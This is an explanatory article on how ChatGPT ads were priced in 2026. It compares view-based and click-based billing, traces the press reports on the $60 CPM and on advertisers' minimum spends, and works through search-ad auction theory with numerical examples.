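# Impression-based pricing and the advertiser model for ChatGPT ads

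## How online advertising is priced, and what a ChatGPT ad is

ChatGPT ads are paid placements that OpenAI shows below its chatbot's answers to people who use the free version or the cheapest subscription. They went live in the United States on 9 February 2026. The first advertisers paid by the view, at $60 per thousand according to the trade publication PPC Land. The obvious comparison for buyers was web search, where people also type in questions but advertisers normally pay by the click. By 31 August, most campaigns instead bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

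### Views, clicks and sales

An impression, also called a view, is one showing of an ad to a user. A click is when the user selects the ad and lands on a page the advertiser has chosen. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. Most impressions don't lead to a click, and most clicks don't lead to a conversion.

Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the standard formula for the click-through rate (CTR) as clicks divided by impressions, so 5 clicks on 100 impressions make a CTR of 5%. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a conversion.

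CPM, or cost per mille (Latin for thousand), is the price of a thousand impressions, whether or not anybody clicks. CPC, or cost per click, is the price of each click, and the advertiser pays nothing for impressions without one. In a system like the one Google's *Cost per click (CPC)* describes, the advertiser sets the most it will pay for a click and often pays less.

In a hypothetical campaign, a shop runs an ad that gets 100,000 impressions, 1,000 clicks and 10 sales. The CTR is 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1%, and the conversion rate is 10 ÷ 1,000, also 1%. If the shop pays by impression at a $60 CPM, the campaign costs 100 × $60, or $6,000, which is $6 per click and $600 per sale.

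If the shop buys by the click at $6, the bill is again $6,000. Two general formulas connect the two ways of buying:

- cost per click under view billing = CPM ÷ (1,000 × CTR)
- effective CPM under click billing = 1,000 × CTR × CPC

The effective CPM is the seller's revenue per thousand impressions, however the ads are billed. At a CTR of 1%, a $6 CPC gives an effective CPM of 1,000 × 0.01 × $6 = $60, so the shop would pay the same with a $60 CPM and has no reason to prefer either one.

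They differ when the campaign does worse than expected. The ad might be dull, so that only half as many people click and sales also fall by half. Or just as many people might click but only half as many buy, perhaps because the shop's website is slow.

| What happens after 100,000 impressions | Bill at $60 CPM | Cost per sale | Bill at $6 CPC | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clicks, 10 sales | $6,000 | $600 | $6,000 | $600 |
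| 500 clicks, 5 sales | $6,000 | $1,200 | $3,000 | $600 |
| 1,000 clicks, 5 sales | $6,000 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $1,200 |

When the shop pays per view, it bears the whole cost of the dull ad. Paying per click shifts that cost to the seller of the ad space, since the same 100,000 impressions now bring in $3,000 and the effective CPM drops to $30. The slow website hurts the shop equally in both cases, and only a price per sale would shift that risk to the seller of the space.

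Whether $600 is a good price for a sale depends on the product. A seller of frying pans couldn't afford it, but a seller of business software might be happy to pay it. A few of the ten buyers may also have been about to buy anyway, so the ads may have produced fewer than ten sales.

An ad system can also optimize for one outcome and charge for another. OpenAI offers campaigns in which its software targets users likely to convert, but the advertiser pays for clicks. This combination of conversion-optimized bidding and click billing is abbreviated oCPC. In the third row of the table, an advertiser using oCPC would pay the full $6,000, even though the software was meant to find buyers and found only half as many.

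An impression has more than one definition. In the loosest sense, it occurs whenever a server delivers an ad to a page, even if the reader never scrolls to it. Google's *Cost-per-thousand viewable impressions (viewable CPM)* sets a stricter test for display ads on websites, requiring half of the ad to be on screen for at least one second, or two seconds for video. Google has been moving its older CPM bids to this standard. The difference matters for ChatGPT because the ad sits below the answer, and someone who stops reading halfway down a long answer may never scroll to it. An advertiser who pays by the view may therefore pay for ads that nobody saw, a problem that advertisers who pay by the click can mostly ignore.

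### Which media sell by which unit

Pricing ads by cost per thousand (CPM) is much older than the internet. Newspapers, radio and television could estimate how many people an ad reached but could not count clicks, and CPM let buyers compare a magazine page with a television spot. Websites later adopted it for display ads such as banners. It suits brand advertising, where a company wants people to recognise its name later and does not expect them to buy something immediately. Google's *Cost-per-thousand impressions (CPM)* describes it as a way to bid on Google's Display Network, the websites and apps on which Google places such ads.

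Search ads work differently because someone who types "waterproof hiking boots" has just said what they want, and a click takes them straight to a shop. The shop can therefore use its own conversion rate and profit margin to work out what a click is worth and how much to pay for it.

Large ad sellers make the same distinction between clicks and impressions in their financial reports. In its 2024 annual report, Alphabet, Google's parent company, measured its search business in paid clicks and cost per click. Clicks rose 5% and cost per click rose 7%. For the Google Network, which consists of other companies' sites that carry Google's ads, it used impressions and cost per impression. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports the number of ad impressions it delivers, which grew 12% in 2025.

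The unit a company reports in is only indirect evidence of the unit it sells in, but for Meta the two seem to match. The advertising-software company AdRoll says in *Cost Per Mille (CPM)* that most Facebook campaigns run on CPM pricing even when the advertiser has set another goal. So, as a rule of thumb, platforms sell brand display and social media ads by the impression and search ads by the click. There are many exceptions, and Google sells both ways.

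A chatbot does not fit neatly on either side. Users often state what they want in more detail than they would in a search box. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI tells marketers that people explain their goals and constraints instead of entering a few keywords. But the answer users came for is already on the screen, so they may have less reason to click on anything.

### What the ad looks like and who sees it

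The standard ChatGPT ad is a small card below the chatbot's answer, marked as sponsored and set apart from it. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the card's parts for advertisers: the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link to a landing page. A sample screen in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a user planning a potluck dinner. A grocer's card below ChatGPT's tips advertises an enchilada kit, with the price and the cooking time. A note on the screen states that ads do not influence the answers.

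A user sees one such unit at a time, though it may hold several images. OpenAI has kept changing the format. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) and the company's help pages describe a visual ad, introduced in October 2026, that appears while ChatGPT is generating a picture and disappears when the picture is done. At the end of that month, OpenAI began rolling out a wider card for desktop screens and opened multi-image ads to all advertisers, according to Schwartz's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026). An impression bought in November may therefore be for a larger and more noticeable ad than one bought in February, which complicates price comparisons over the year.

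Whether a person sees ads depends mainly on what they pay. Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States when OpenAI announced the ads. They do not appear on Plus, Pro, or the plans for businesses and schools. Plus cost $20 a month and Pro cost $200 at the time, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). Advertisers therefore can't reach the people who have shown themselves most willing to pay for ChatGPT.

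A second OpenAI help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists several further exclusions. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18, or whom its software predicts to be under 18 from signs such as usage patterns and conversation topics. It also shows no ads in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory, or in conversations near sensitive subjects such as personal health, mental health or politics.

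The February test covered only logged-in adults. By May, as Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported, advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users. The age rule applies to accounts, so OpenAI shows logged-out users only ads that are suitable for all ages.

Free users can turn off ads without paying, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers do not have this option. To avoid ads, they must upgrade to Plus or switch to Free and turn ads off there.

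### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI published five advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), before it showed any ads. They are "mission alignment" (advertising should help make AI more widely available), "answer independence", "conversation privacy", "choice and control", and "long-term value" (OpenAI commits to putting user trust ahead of revenue and not optimizing for time spent in ChatGPT). Two of these principles affect what an advertiser can buy.

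Answer independence means that ads do not change what ChatGPT tells the user. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter a response. For example, an advertiser can buy the space under an answer about hiking boots, but not a recommendation in the answer. By default, the model does not have access to the ad below its answer, so a user who wants to ask about the ad has to share it with ChatGPT through a menu.

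Conversation privacy means that advertisers do not see chats, chat histories, memories or personal details, and that OpenAI does not sell user data to them. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. The one exception OpenAI names is that an advertiser sees any messages a user chooses to send it through an ad.

This promise covers only privacy from advertisers, which OpenAI can offer because it matches ads to chats itself. Its ad system does use the conversation, which is how an ad for an enchilada kit ends up under a potluck plan. If the user has left personalization on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory and how the user has reacted to earlier ads. With personalization off, it uses only the current chat and basic context such as language and general location.

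These are OpenAI's statements about its own product. In a March update to its launch post, the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates, but gave no figures for either.

### From announcement to launch

According to PPC Land, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued an internal "code red" on 2 December 2025 that paused all work on advertising. On 16 January 2026, the company announced that it would test ads in the United States in the coming weeks, and the test began on 9 February.

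ChatGPT ads first launched abroad on 16 and 17 April, in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the trade newsletter The Keyword. By 11 August they had also launched in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and 31 European countries were due to follow later that month. On 21 October, OpenAI put the total at 89 countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's briefing that day, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, gave a total of 83, but its count of 63 countries in September plus the 26 new ones adds up to 89.

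OpenAI says ads help pay for the expensive computing infrastructure that its free and low-cost plans need. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described a push to diversify revenue before a possible stock-market listing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) linked the decision to run ads to leaked internal projections of a $14 billion loss. It also noted that Altman had called the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024.

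## What was reported in January 2026

OpenAI's post announcing the test on 16 January 2026 described where the ads would appear and which users would see them, but did not include a price, billing unit or minimum spend. The press reported those details over the next three weeks, mostly citing unnamed sources. The first details appeared in The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies.

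### Billing by the view

On 20 January, Catherine Perloff and Sri Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI had begun offering ads to dozens of advertisers. They cited "two people familiar with the matter", who could have worked for OpenAI, an agency or an advertiser. The sources said OpenAI would charge by the view at first, unlike Google and Amazon, which typically charge for clicks on search ads. OpenAI wanted each advertiser to commit less than $1 million over a trial of several weeks, with the first ads in early February. It had no self-service tool for buying ads but was working on one.

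Reuters relayed the story within hours in *OpenAI to start offering chatbot ads to advertisers, The Information reports* (Sultan, 2026). The agency could not immediately verify it, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours.

Some retellings made the sourcing sound firmer than it was. The headline of Keegan's *OpenAI shares how it will charge for ChatGPT ads* credits OpenAI with the news, although the text correctly cites The Information. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads reshape digital playbook with view-based pricing*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, goes a little further and attributes the billing unit to "early terms of service for brands". EMARKETER doesn't quote any such terms, which would be better evidence than two anonymous people, and the other details in its summary match The Information's report.

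OpenAI later confirmed what the anonymous sources had said about impression-based pricing. Its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), posted on 5 May, states that advertisers in the first phase bought ads at a cost per thousand impressions (CPM). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) adds that this was their only option during the pilot.

### The $60 price

The price came from a second article in The Information, by Ann Gehan and Catherine Perloff, which was out by 26 January. They wrote that OpenAI was charging prices well above Meta's and comparable to those for NFL (American football) broadcasts, which carry some of the most expensive advertising on television. The article is behind a paywall, so many readers learned the figure, about $60 per thousand views, from other outlets. On 26 January, Bonifield (2026) repeated it for the technology site The Verge in *OpenAI is working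 out how much to charge for ChatGPT ads*, and Tubefilter reported it in *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). Both credit The Information and describe $60 as triple what Meta usually charges.

"Triple" is at the low end of what the available figures support, since it implies a Meta price of $20 per thousand views. The Keyword's *OpenAI sets early ChatGPT ad pricing at about $60 CPM* cites data from the company Affect Group that put Meta's usual range at $10 to $15, with a maximum of $15 to $20. The ChatGPT price was four to six times the usual Meta price.

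ChatGPT ads and NFL commercials were similar in price per thousand viewers, not in total price, although the headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT or Super Bowl* suggested that the ads could cost as much as a prime NFL slot. At $60 per thousand, a commercial that reached 20 million people would cost $1.2 million, more than OpenAI was asking any of its first advertisers to spend in total. TechRadar also wrote that OpenAI was "internally considering" rates as high as $60, while The Information described prices the company was already charging.

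All these retellings go back to one article, so they don't make it more reliable. The trade publication Digiday did its own reporting. Its article *OpenAI’s plan for ChatGPT ads starts with brands, not agencies*, published in the first week of February, gave the same $60 rate, drawing on ad executives who had spoken to OpenAI. This is useful support but may not be fully independent, because most of the more than 23 agencies Digiday contacted knew about the ads only from leaks, gossip or press reports, which by then included the $60 figure.

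OpenAI's rules for the test help explain why no named source gave the price. According to Digiday, partners could not discuss pricing, deal terms or results, and OpenAI had to approve their materials in advance. OpenAI's own posts of 9 February and 5 May don't include a price either. Digiday again gave $60 as the launch rate in April, when some advertisers were already paying as little as $25. Press reports agree on the $60 figure, but it is not a published rate.

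### How much advertisers had to commit

Reports also confused the size of the commitments. OpenAI was asking for less than $1 million, but some coverage soon dropped the words "less than". On 22 January, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI To Charge Based On Ad View Impressions, Not Clicks* (2026) mentioned "$1 million commitments" directly above a quotation from The Information with the correct wording. MediaPost's *Beta Brands Begin Testing ChatGPT Ads, Budgets = $1M Each* gives the wrong figure in both its headline and its text.

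*The $1M Minimum*, an article from the marketing agency Single Grain, gave $1 million as the minimum, although earlier reports had given it as the maximum. Single Grain noticed that other reports gave $200,000 to $250,000 and suggested that the programme might have had several tiers or stages, but a copying error is a simpler explanation.

The lower figures come from the advertising magazine Adweek. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI begins tightly controlled ad test on ChatGPT with US$200,000 minimum buy* (2026), which relayed Adweek's report on 3 February, says OpenAI confirmed to the magazine that it was asking for at least $200,000. People familiar with the talks said OpenAI had approached four clients of Adthena, a company that analyses search advertising, with minimums of about $250,000. The Keyword's *OpenAI sets $200,000 minimum spend for early ChatGPT ads* adds that other sources told Adweek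 OpenAI had requested $100,000 to $125,000.

OpenAI confirmed a minimum of $200,000, but some advertisers heard $250,000. Later accounts often give only one of these figures. Quartz puts the original minimum at $250,000. PPC Land's *OpenAI's Ads Manager is live and the barrier to entry just dropped* also gives $250,000 at first, then explains that some agencies heard that figure while OpenAI confirmed $200,000.

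The reports of $250,000 may also share a source. Digiday attributed its report to ad executives familiar with the meetings and quoted Adthena's chief executive, Phillip Thune, in the same article.

A strict minimum of $200,000 seems inconsistent with requests for $100,000. Digiday explains the difference by saying that talks sometimes opened at around $250,000 and the final amount was negotiated. The table shows how many views each amount would have bought at $60 per thousand.

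| Commitment | Where the figure comes from | Views at a $60 CPM |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $125,000 | Lowest requests, from unnamed sources | 1.7 to 2.1 million |
| $200,000 | Minimum that OpenAI confirmed to Adweek | 3.3 million |
| $250,000 | Minimum that some of Adthena's clients heard | 4.2 million |
| $1 million | Ceiling in The Information's first report | 16.7 million |

These were large sums for an untried format, and Thune described the clients OpenAI had approached as "the biggest of the big." In *ChatGPT $200K minimums for ad beta signals OpenAI’s push to monetize scale*, EMARKETER listed retail, streaming and internet services as the main categories and expected the first campaigns to run through March.

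Accounts differ on how OpenAI reached these companies. The Keyword, citing The Information, wrote that OpenAI went through agencies. Digiday reported that OpenAI was approaching brands directly, and the few agencies that told Digiday they knew of the pitch had heard about it from their clients. OpenAI's May post supports Digiday's version, saying that OpenAI started by working directly with a small group of advertisers and added partners later. By May, the minimum had fallen to $50,000 and OpenAI was removing it, according to Axios.

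### Why OpenAI started with views

None of the January reports gave OpenAI's reason for charging by the view. On 5 May, in the post that introduced click bidding, the company said it had used CPM "as a preliminary means to understand demand, delivery, and early performance". In June, The Media Leader's *OpenAI wants $100bn of ad revenue. But it can’t ‘guarantee’ brand safety* (2026) quoted Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, who called the choice "pragmatic", because OpenAI had wanted to put a first version on the market and get "water running through the pipes".

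These are OpenAI's only explanations on record, and it gave both after adding click bidding, when it had an interest in presenting view billing as a first step. Earlier evidence does suggest the company always meant to add other options. In its launch post of 9 February, OpenAI promised additional "buying models". Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT*, from April, mentions that an early build of Ads Manager already had a label for CPC.

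Learning is a less convincing reason to charge for views rather than clicks. A system that charges for clicks still has to count views, so OpenAI could have studied demand and delivery either way. Shomair's reason, speed, better explains the choice.

In April, Quartz gave a technical version of the same idea, writing that OpenAI could sign up brands quickly by charging for views, without first building a system to track clicks. Quartz was retelling an April article by Digiday, which made the point as its own analysis and cited no source for it. OpenAI did not respond to Digiday's request for comment.

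Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because OpenAI was counting clicks from the start. Its launch post promised advertisers totals that included clicks, and the documents that Digiday reviewed before the launch also included them. To charge for clicks, though, a seller also needs a way to set prices, a way to filter out accidental or fraudulent clicks, and totals reliable enough to put on a bill. OpenAI may well have lacked some of this in February. Shomair's remark in June that the company aspired to "a much more sophisticated adtech stack" is consistent with that, but no source in the reporting confirms it.

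A better documented gap was in tracking what people did after a click. An agency executive told Digiday (*‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*, May) that OpenAI had stressed brand advertising because the pilot had no conversion pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports purchases and sign-ups back to the seller of the ad. OpenAI could still charge for clicks without a pixel, because clicks happen inside ChatGPT. But the ads were hard to sell to companies that judge advertising by sales, which left brand advertisers, who are used to paying by the view.

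The executive also recalled OpenAI telling advertisers not to take the money from their search budgets. But in February, two other executives had told Digiday that OpenAI was asking for a share of those budgets. Either the pitch changed during the pilot or it varied by advertiser.

Several writers compared OpenAI with Meta. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts selling ChatGPT ads, charges by views instead of clicks* described the company as following the approach of social media platforms. The billing is similar, though there is no evidence that OpenAI copied Meta. But Meta can also tell an advertiser whether people bought something after seeing an ad, so the advertiser can judge whether the views were worth their price. The Information reported that OpenAI would not provide this at first. The first ChatGPT advertisers were paying at least three times Meta's usual price and getting much less information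 about the results.

The Decoder also suggested that view billing "could signal" that chatbot users click on links less often than people who use search engines. Its next article on the subject, *OpenAI reportedly launches ChatGPT ads at premium TV prices*, called this "likely" but cited no new source. EMARKETER similarly guessed that the pricing "may reflect a lack of confidence in click-through rates". The Decoder pointed to Perplexity, an AI search engine that also charged by the view and whose ad business began in November 2024, according to Digiday. But a new ad seller might choose view billing because it is simple, regardless of how often its users click, so two companies making the same choice is weak evidence of low click rates.

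The guess is reasonable, since a $6 click price matches a $60 CPM only if 1% of views lead to a click. At 0.2%, OpenAI would have earned $12 per thousand views. It had not yet begun its public test in January, so it had no click rate from that test. OpenAI may have charged for views because it expected few clicks or because it did not know how many to expect, and the January reports do not show which.

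## Impression pricing compared with search-ad auctions

When OpenAI set its first prices, neither the company nor its advertisers knew how often people would click on an ad in ChatGPT. Search engines have the same problem on a smaller scale with each new ad. They charge for clicks but rank ads by the revenue they expect from each impression, so a wrong estimate of the click rate costs them money.

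The theory of search-ad auctions applies fairly well to ChatGPT ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) points out that it fits best where the ad is a discrete, sponsored unit. It fits less well where advertisers pay to influence the generated text, which OpenAI says it does not allow.

### How a search engine auctions clicks

The standard search-ad auction is the generalized second-price auction, or GSP. Each advertiser states the most it will pay for a click from someone who searches for a certain keyword. When someone searches for that keyword, the search engine ranks the competing ads and shows them in that order from the top of the page.

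In the simplest version, ads are ranked only by bid, and each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) reports that Yahoo still worked this way in 2006. A high bid earns the search engine nothing if nobody clicks the ad. Google therefore multiplied each bid by a quality score, which at first was just the ad's estimated CTR.

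The economist Hal Varian worked out the resulting prices. In the notation of Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, the advertiser in position *s* bids *b*ₛ per click and has a quality of *e*ₛ, which can be read here as its expected CTR. Google ranks the ads by *b*ₛ × *e*ₛ and charges each advertiser the least that would keep its place:

price per click = (*b*ₛ₊₁ × *e*ₛ₊₁) ÷ *e*ₛ

The winner pays the next ad's score divided by the winner's own expected CTR. Varian's *Online Ad Auctions* (2009) adds that if there are fewer bidders than positions, the last bidder pays a minimum price. Google later added other factors to the quality score, such as the relevance of the ad's text, so outsiders can no longer calculate its prices this easily.

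In an invented example, two advertisers compete for a single position.

| | Advertiser A | Advertiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $4 | $3 |
| Expected CTR | 1% | 2% |
| Score (bid × CTR) | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| Score per thousand impressions | $40 | $60 |

B wins despite its lower bid. It pays $2 per click ($0.04 ÷ 0.02), and at 20 clicks per thousand impressions the search engine gets an effective CPM of $40. If the search engine had ranked the ads by bid alone, A would have won and paid B's bid of $3 per click. At 10 clicks per thousand impressions, that would have brought in $30.

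B pays $40 per thousand impressions, exactly what A offered, because the formula always charges the winner the runner-up's offer for the same impressions. Slides published by the American Antitrust Institute (2018) explain that the search engine multiplies each per-click bid by the ad's "clickability" to get a per-impression bid, and that showing one ad uses an impression another ad could have had.

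So a click auction is in effect an auction of impressions, with the price converted to a price per click for billing. If A and B had bid $40 and $60 per thousand impressions, B would still have won and paid $40. The two forms of billing give different results only when the actual CTR differs from the estimate.

The formula also lowers the price per click for ads that people are more likely to click. Google (2008) explained that an ad with twice the quality of its competitor pays roughly half as much per click. In the example, A would have to pay $4 per click to earn the search engine as much as B does at $2.

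### Truthful bidding with one position and with several

A truthful bid equals what a click is worth to the advertiser. Suppose a click is worth $3 to B, so its $3 bid is truthful. B's bid decides whether it wins, but A's score sets the price. If B bid $2.50, it would still win and still pay $2. If it bid $1.90, it would lose clicks that would each have made it $1. Bidding above $3 would change the outcome only if A's score were higher than $0.06, and B would then pay more than $3 for clicks worth $3. B therefore can't do better than to bid $3, whatever A does.

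With a single position, GSP is the same as the ordinary second-price auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. With several positions, a bid also determines which position the advertiser gets, and a lower one may be almost as good and much cheaper.

Edelman and colleagues give an example in which an advertiser makes more money by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. If everybody bids truthfully, the $10 advertiser gets the top position, pays $4 per click and makes ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If it bids only $3, it drops to the second position, pays $2 per click and makes ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592 an hour.

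In his paper, Varian suggests looking at the cost of the extra clicks. The top position costs $800 an hour and the second costs $398, so moving up means paying $402 more for one extra click, which this advertiser values at $10. If the second position got only 100 clicks, the advertiser would make $800 there after paying for them, and would prefer the top position, where it makes $1,200. Truthful bidding is therefore sometimes best under GSP, but an advertiser has to know the other bids and click rates to tell when it is.

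The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction avoids this problem by charging each advertiser for the value it takes away from the others. In the example with 200 and 199 clicks, the top advertiser takes one click, worth $4, from the $4 advertiser and 199 clicks, worth $398, from the $2 advertiser, which is left without a slot. The top advertiser pays $402 instead of $800, makes $1,598, and has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines kept GSP partly because VCG is hard to explain to advertisers and they couldn't be sure how switching would affect revenue.

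ChatGPT's standard format shows one ad unit at a time, so the simple, single-position case applies. An auction for several positions would be relevant if chatbots placed ads at different points in an answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system and uses VCG to keep bidding approximately truthful. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions, an ordinary laptop computed the result in about 1.25 seconds.

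Even when there is only one ad position, the advice to bid what a click is worth helps only advertisers that know that value. A shop that has run search campaigns for years can estimate the value of a search click well. The first ChatGPT advertisers had no conversion pixel, so they could only guess whether a ChatGPT click was worth more or less than a search click.

### What happens when the expected click rate is wrong

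In the first example, the search engine predicted a 2% CTR for B's ad. Suppose the true CTR is 1%, and a click is still worth $3 to B.

| Per thousand impressions | Clicks | Value to B | B's bill at $2 per click | B's bill at a $40 CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTR of 2%, as expected | 20 | $60 | $40 | $40 |
| CTR of 1% | 10 | $30 | $20 | $40 |

Under click billing, B makes less than it hoped but still gains $1 on every click, and the search engine's revenue falls by half. Under impression billing, the seller still receives the full $40, and B loses $10 because it has in effect paid $4 for each click worth $3.

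Click billing also hurts A, who doesn't appear in the table. With the correct CTR, B's score would have been only $0.03, and A would have won at $3 per click. Per thousand impressions, A would have made a $10 profit if its $4 bid was truthful, and the search engine would have earned $30 instead of $20. Under impression billing, A loses because B overestimates its own CTR. Had B known its true CTR, it would have bid $30 per thousand impressions, and A would have won at that price.

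The seller has to predict the click-through rate under click billing, while the advertiser has to predict it under impression billing. In *Hybrid Keyword Search Auctions*, Goel and Munagala (2008) describe paying by the click as an informal way of sharing risk between a seller who is uncertain about clicks and an advertiser who is uncertain about sales. They note that if the click rate and the conversion rate were both known precisely, it would make no difference whether advertisers paid by the impression, the click or the sale.

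Edelman and colleagues reach a similar view by asking what is being sold. An advertiser cares about the cost of finding a customer, while a search engine cares about its revenue per search. Satisfying either one fully would put all the risk on the other, and selling clicks is a "middle ground".

Sellers can correct their estimates as clicks come in. Goel and Munagala use a standard statistical model in which the seller treats its first estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier impressions, then adds the real impressions and clicks. Suppose the 2% estimate for B counts as 200 clicks on 10,000 earlier impressions. If B's ad then gets clicks at its true rate of 1%, B keeps winning for 20,000 impressions before its score falls to A's level. At $10 in lost revenue per thousand impressions, the mistake costs the search engine about $200.

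A seller could correct its first estimate sooner by giving it less weight. If the estimate counted as only 100 earlier impressions, about 200 new ones would be enough to correct it. But at a CTR of 1%, 200 impressions produce two clicks on average and could easily produce none or five, so the seller would often drop good ads by mistake. Goel and Munagala say low click rates and rare keywords are the main reasons prediction is difficult.

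A large search engine can absorb a $200 mistake on one new ad because it has reliable click-rate estimates for most of its other ads. When ChatGPT ads launched in February 2026, they were all new. If OpenAI had charged by the click, its estimates could all have been too high or all too low. It charged for views instead, which shifted that risk to advertisers.

Sellers also usually prefer to be paid in this order. MarTech's *Pay Per What?* explains that the seller's risk rises from impressions to clicks to conversions. It says that outside auctions, a publisher may sell as much space as possible by the impression, then offer the rest by the click, and accept payment per conversion only as a last resort. OpenAI also started with impressions and added clicks later, which fits this preference but fits equally well with the company's own explanation that it wanted to launch quickly.

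### The break-even click-through rate

An advertiser that can choose between the two kinds of billing needs to know the CTR at which they cost the same. Setting the CPM equal to the effective CPM under click billing, 1,000 × CTR × CPC, and solving for the CTR gives:

break-even CTR = CPM ÷ (1,000 × CPC)

The table uses the reported launch price of $60 and the $25 that some advertisers were paying by April.

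| Price per thousand impressions | Break-even CTR for a $3 click | Break-even CTR for a $5 click |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 2% | 1.2% |
| $25 | 0.83% | 0.5% |

Paying for impressions gives the advertiser cheaper clicks than paying by the click only if the ad's CTR is above the break-even rate. At a $60 CPM and a CTR of 0.5%, each click costs $12, four times what a shop with a $3 target wants to pay.

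This calculation should use the price of an equally valuable click elsewhere as the CPC. A shop that pays $3 for a search click might find that visitors from ChatGPT are twice as likely to buy. It could then afford $6 per click, and its break-even click-through rate at a $60 CPM would fall from 2% to 1%. If those visitors were half as likely to buy, the break-even rate would rise to 4%.

The formula also assumes that an ad without a click is worth nothing. This is roughly true for a shop that wants immediate orders, but not for a brand advertiser. If a thousand views are worth *V* to the advertiser even without clicks, the break-even rate becomes (CPM − *V*) ÷ (1,000 × CPC). If an advertiser values the views alone at $15 per thousand, which is near the top of Meta's usual price range, the 2% in the table drops to 1.5%, and if it values them at $60, the rate drops to zero.

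A brand advertiser may therefore have paid a reasonable price for its ChatGPT ads even if their CTR is low, but it needs other evidence that the views had an effect, such as a survey of people who saw the ads.

Break-even rates can also reduce revenue for a seller that offers both kinds of billing at fixed prices. Advertisers who know that their ads get many clicks will pay by the impression, and those whose ads get few will pay by the click, so each group chooses the option that earns the seller less. Edelman and Lee (2008), in *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction*, found a similar pattern when advertisers could pay by the click or by the purchase. Those whose websites were best at turning visitors into buyers preferred to pay by the click, and those with weaker sites preferred to pay by the purchase.

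### Auctions that accept both kinds of bid

The billing unit and the way the price is set are separate choices. Starting in 1994, early web advertisers negotiated contracts at a flat fee per thousand impressions. By 2009, Facebook and Google's network of partner sites each ran auctions in which advertisers bidding by the impression competed for the same ad space as those bidding by the click.

The press reported that the first ChatGPT ads had a quoted price of about $60 per thousand views. Search ads are instead priced by auction and usually billed per click, but most of the coverage mentioned only the billing difference. According to Qiu and Mei, OpenAI's documentation later described a relevance-weighted second-price auction for both impressions and clicks.

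A fixed price and an auction can give quite different results even when both charge by impression. At a fixed CPM of $60, advertiser A from the earlier example would not buy, because a thousand impressions are worth only $40 to it. B values them at $60 and would just be willing to buy, so the seller would earn $20 more than in the auction. But if B expected a CTR of 1.9% instead of 2%, it would not buy either, and the seller would earn nothing. A seller that sets its price too high can't sell the unsold impressions later.

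Goel and Munagala proposed an auction in which an advertiser can bid both per impression and per click. The seller multiplies the click bid by the expected click-through rate to convert it into an impression bid, then uses the higher of the advertiser's two bids. The advertiser with the highest bid wins and pays the second-highest advertiser's bid, converted into a price per click if the winning bid was a click bid.

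An auction with impression bids helps advertisers who know more about their ads than the seller does. Suppose a third advertiser, C, competes only with A. C values a click at $3 and knows that its CTR is 3%, but the seller expects 1%. In an auction with click bids, C's truthful bid counts as only $30 per thousand impressions and loses to A's $40. To win, C would have to bid more than $4 and then pay $4 for each click. At its true CTR, C would pay $120 per thousand impressions for clicks worth $90.

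C can avoid this by bidding $90 per thousand impressions. It then wins, pays $40 and gets 30 clicks at about $1.33 each. As the ad runs, the seller also learns its true CTR, and C can then go back to bidding per click at the same cost.

Goel and Munagala compared the seller's revenue under hybrid and pure click auctions, assuming that advertisers knew their own CTRs, were risk-neutral and considered only the next impression. The hybrid could earn at most about 37% less than the pure click auction. For obscure keywords, where the seller's CTR estimates are poor, the pure click auction could earn nearly 100% less than the hybrid.

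ChatGPT ads in early 2026 resembled an obscure keyword in that the seller had little data for predicting the click-through rate (CTR). But impression bids are an advantage only when advertisers can predict the CTR themselves, and no advertiser had run an ad in ChatGPT before. Goel and Munagala found that when advertisers are uncertain of their CTR, those who dislike risk should bid by the click, because each click then brings a known profit. Impression bids suit those willing to gamble on the number of clicks or to pay extra for an experiment.

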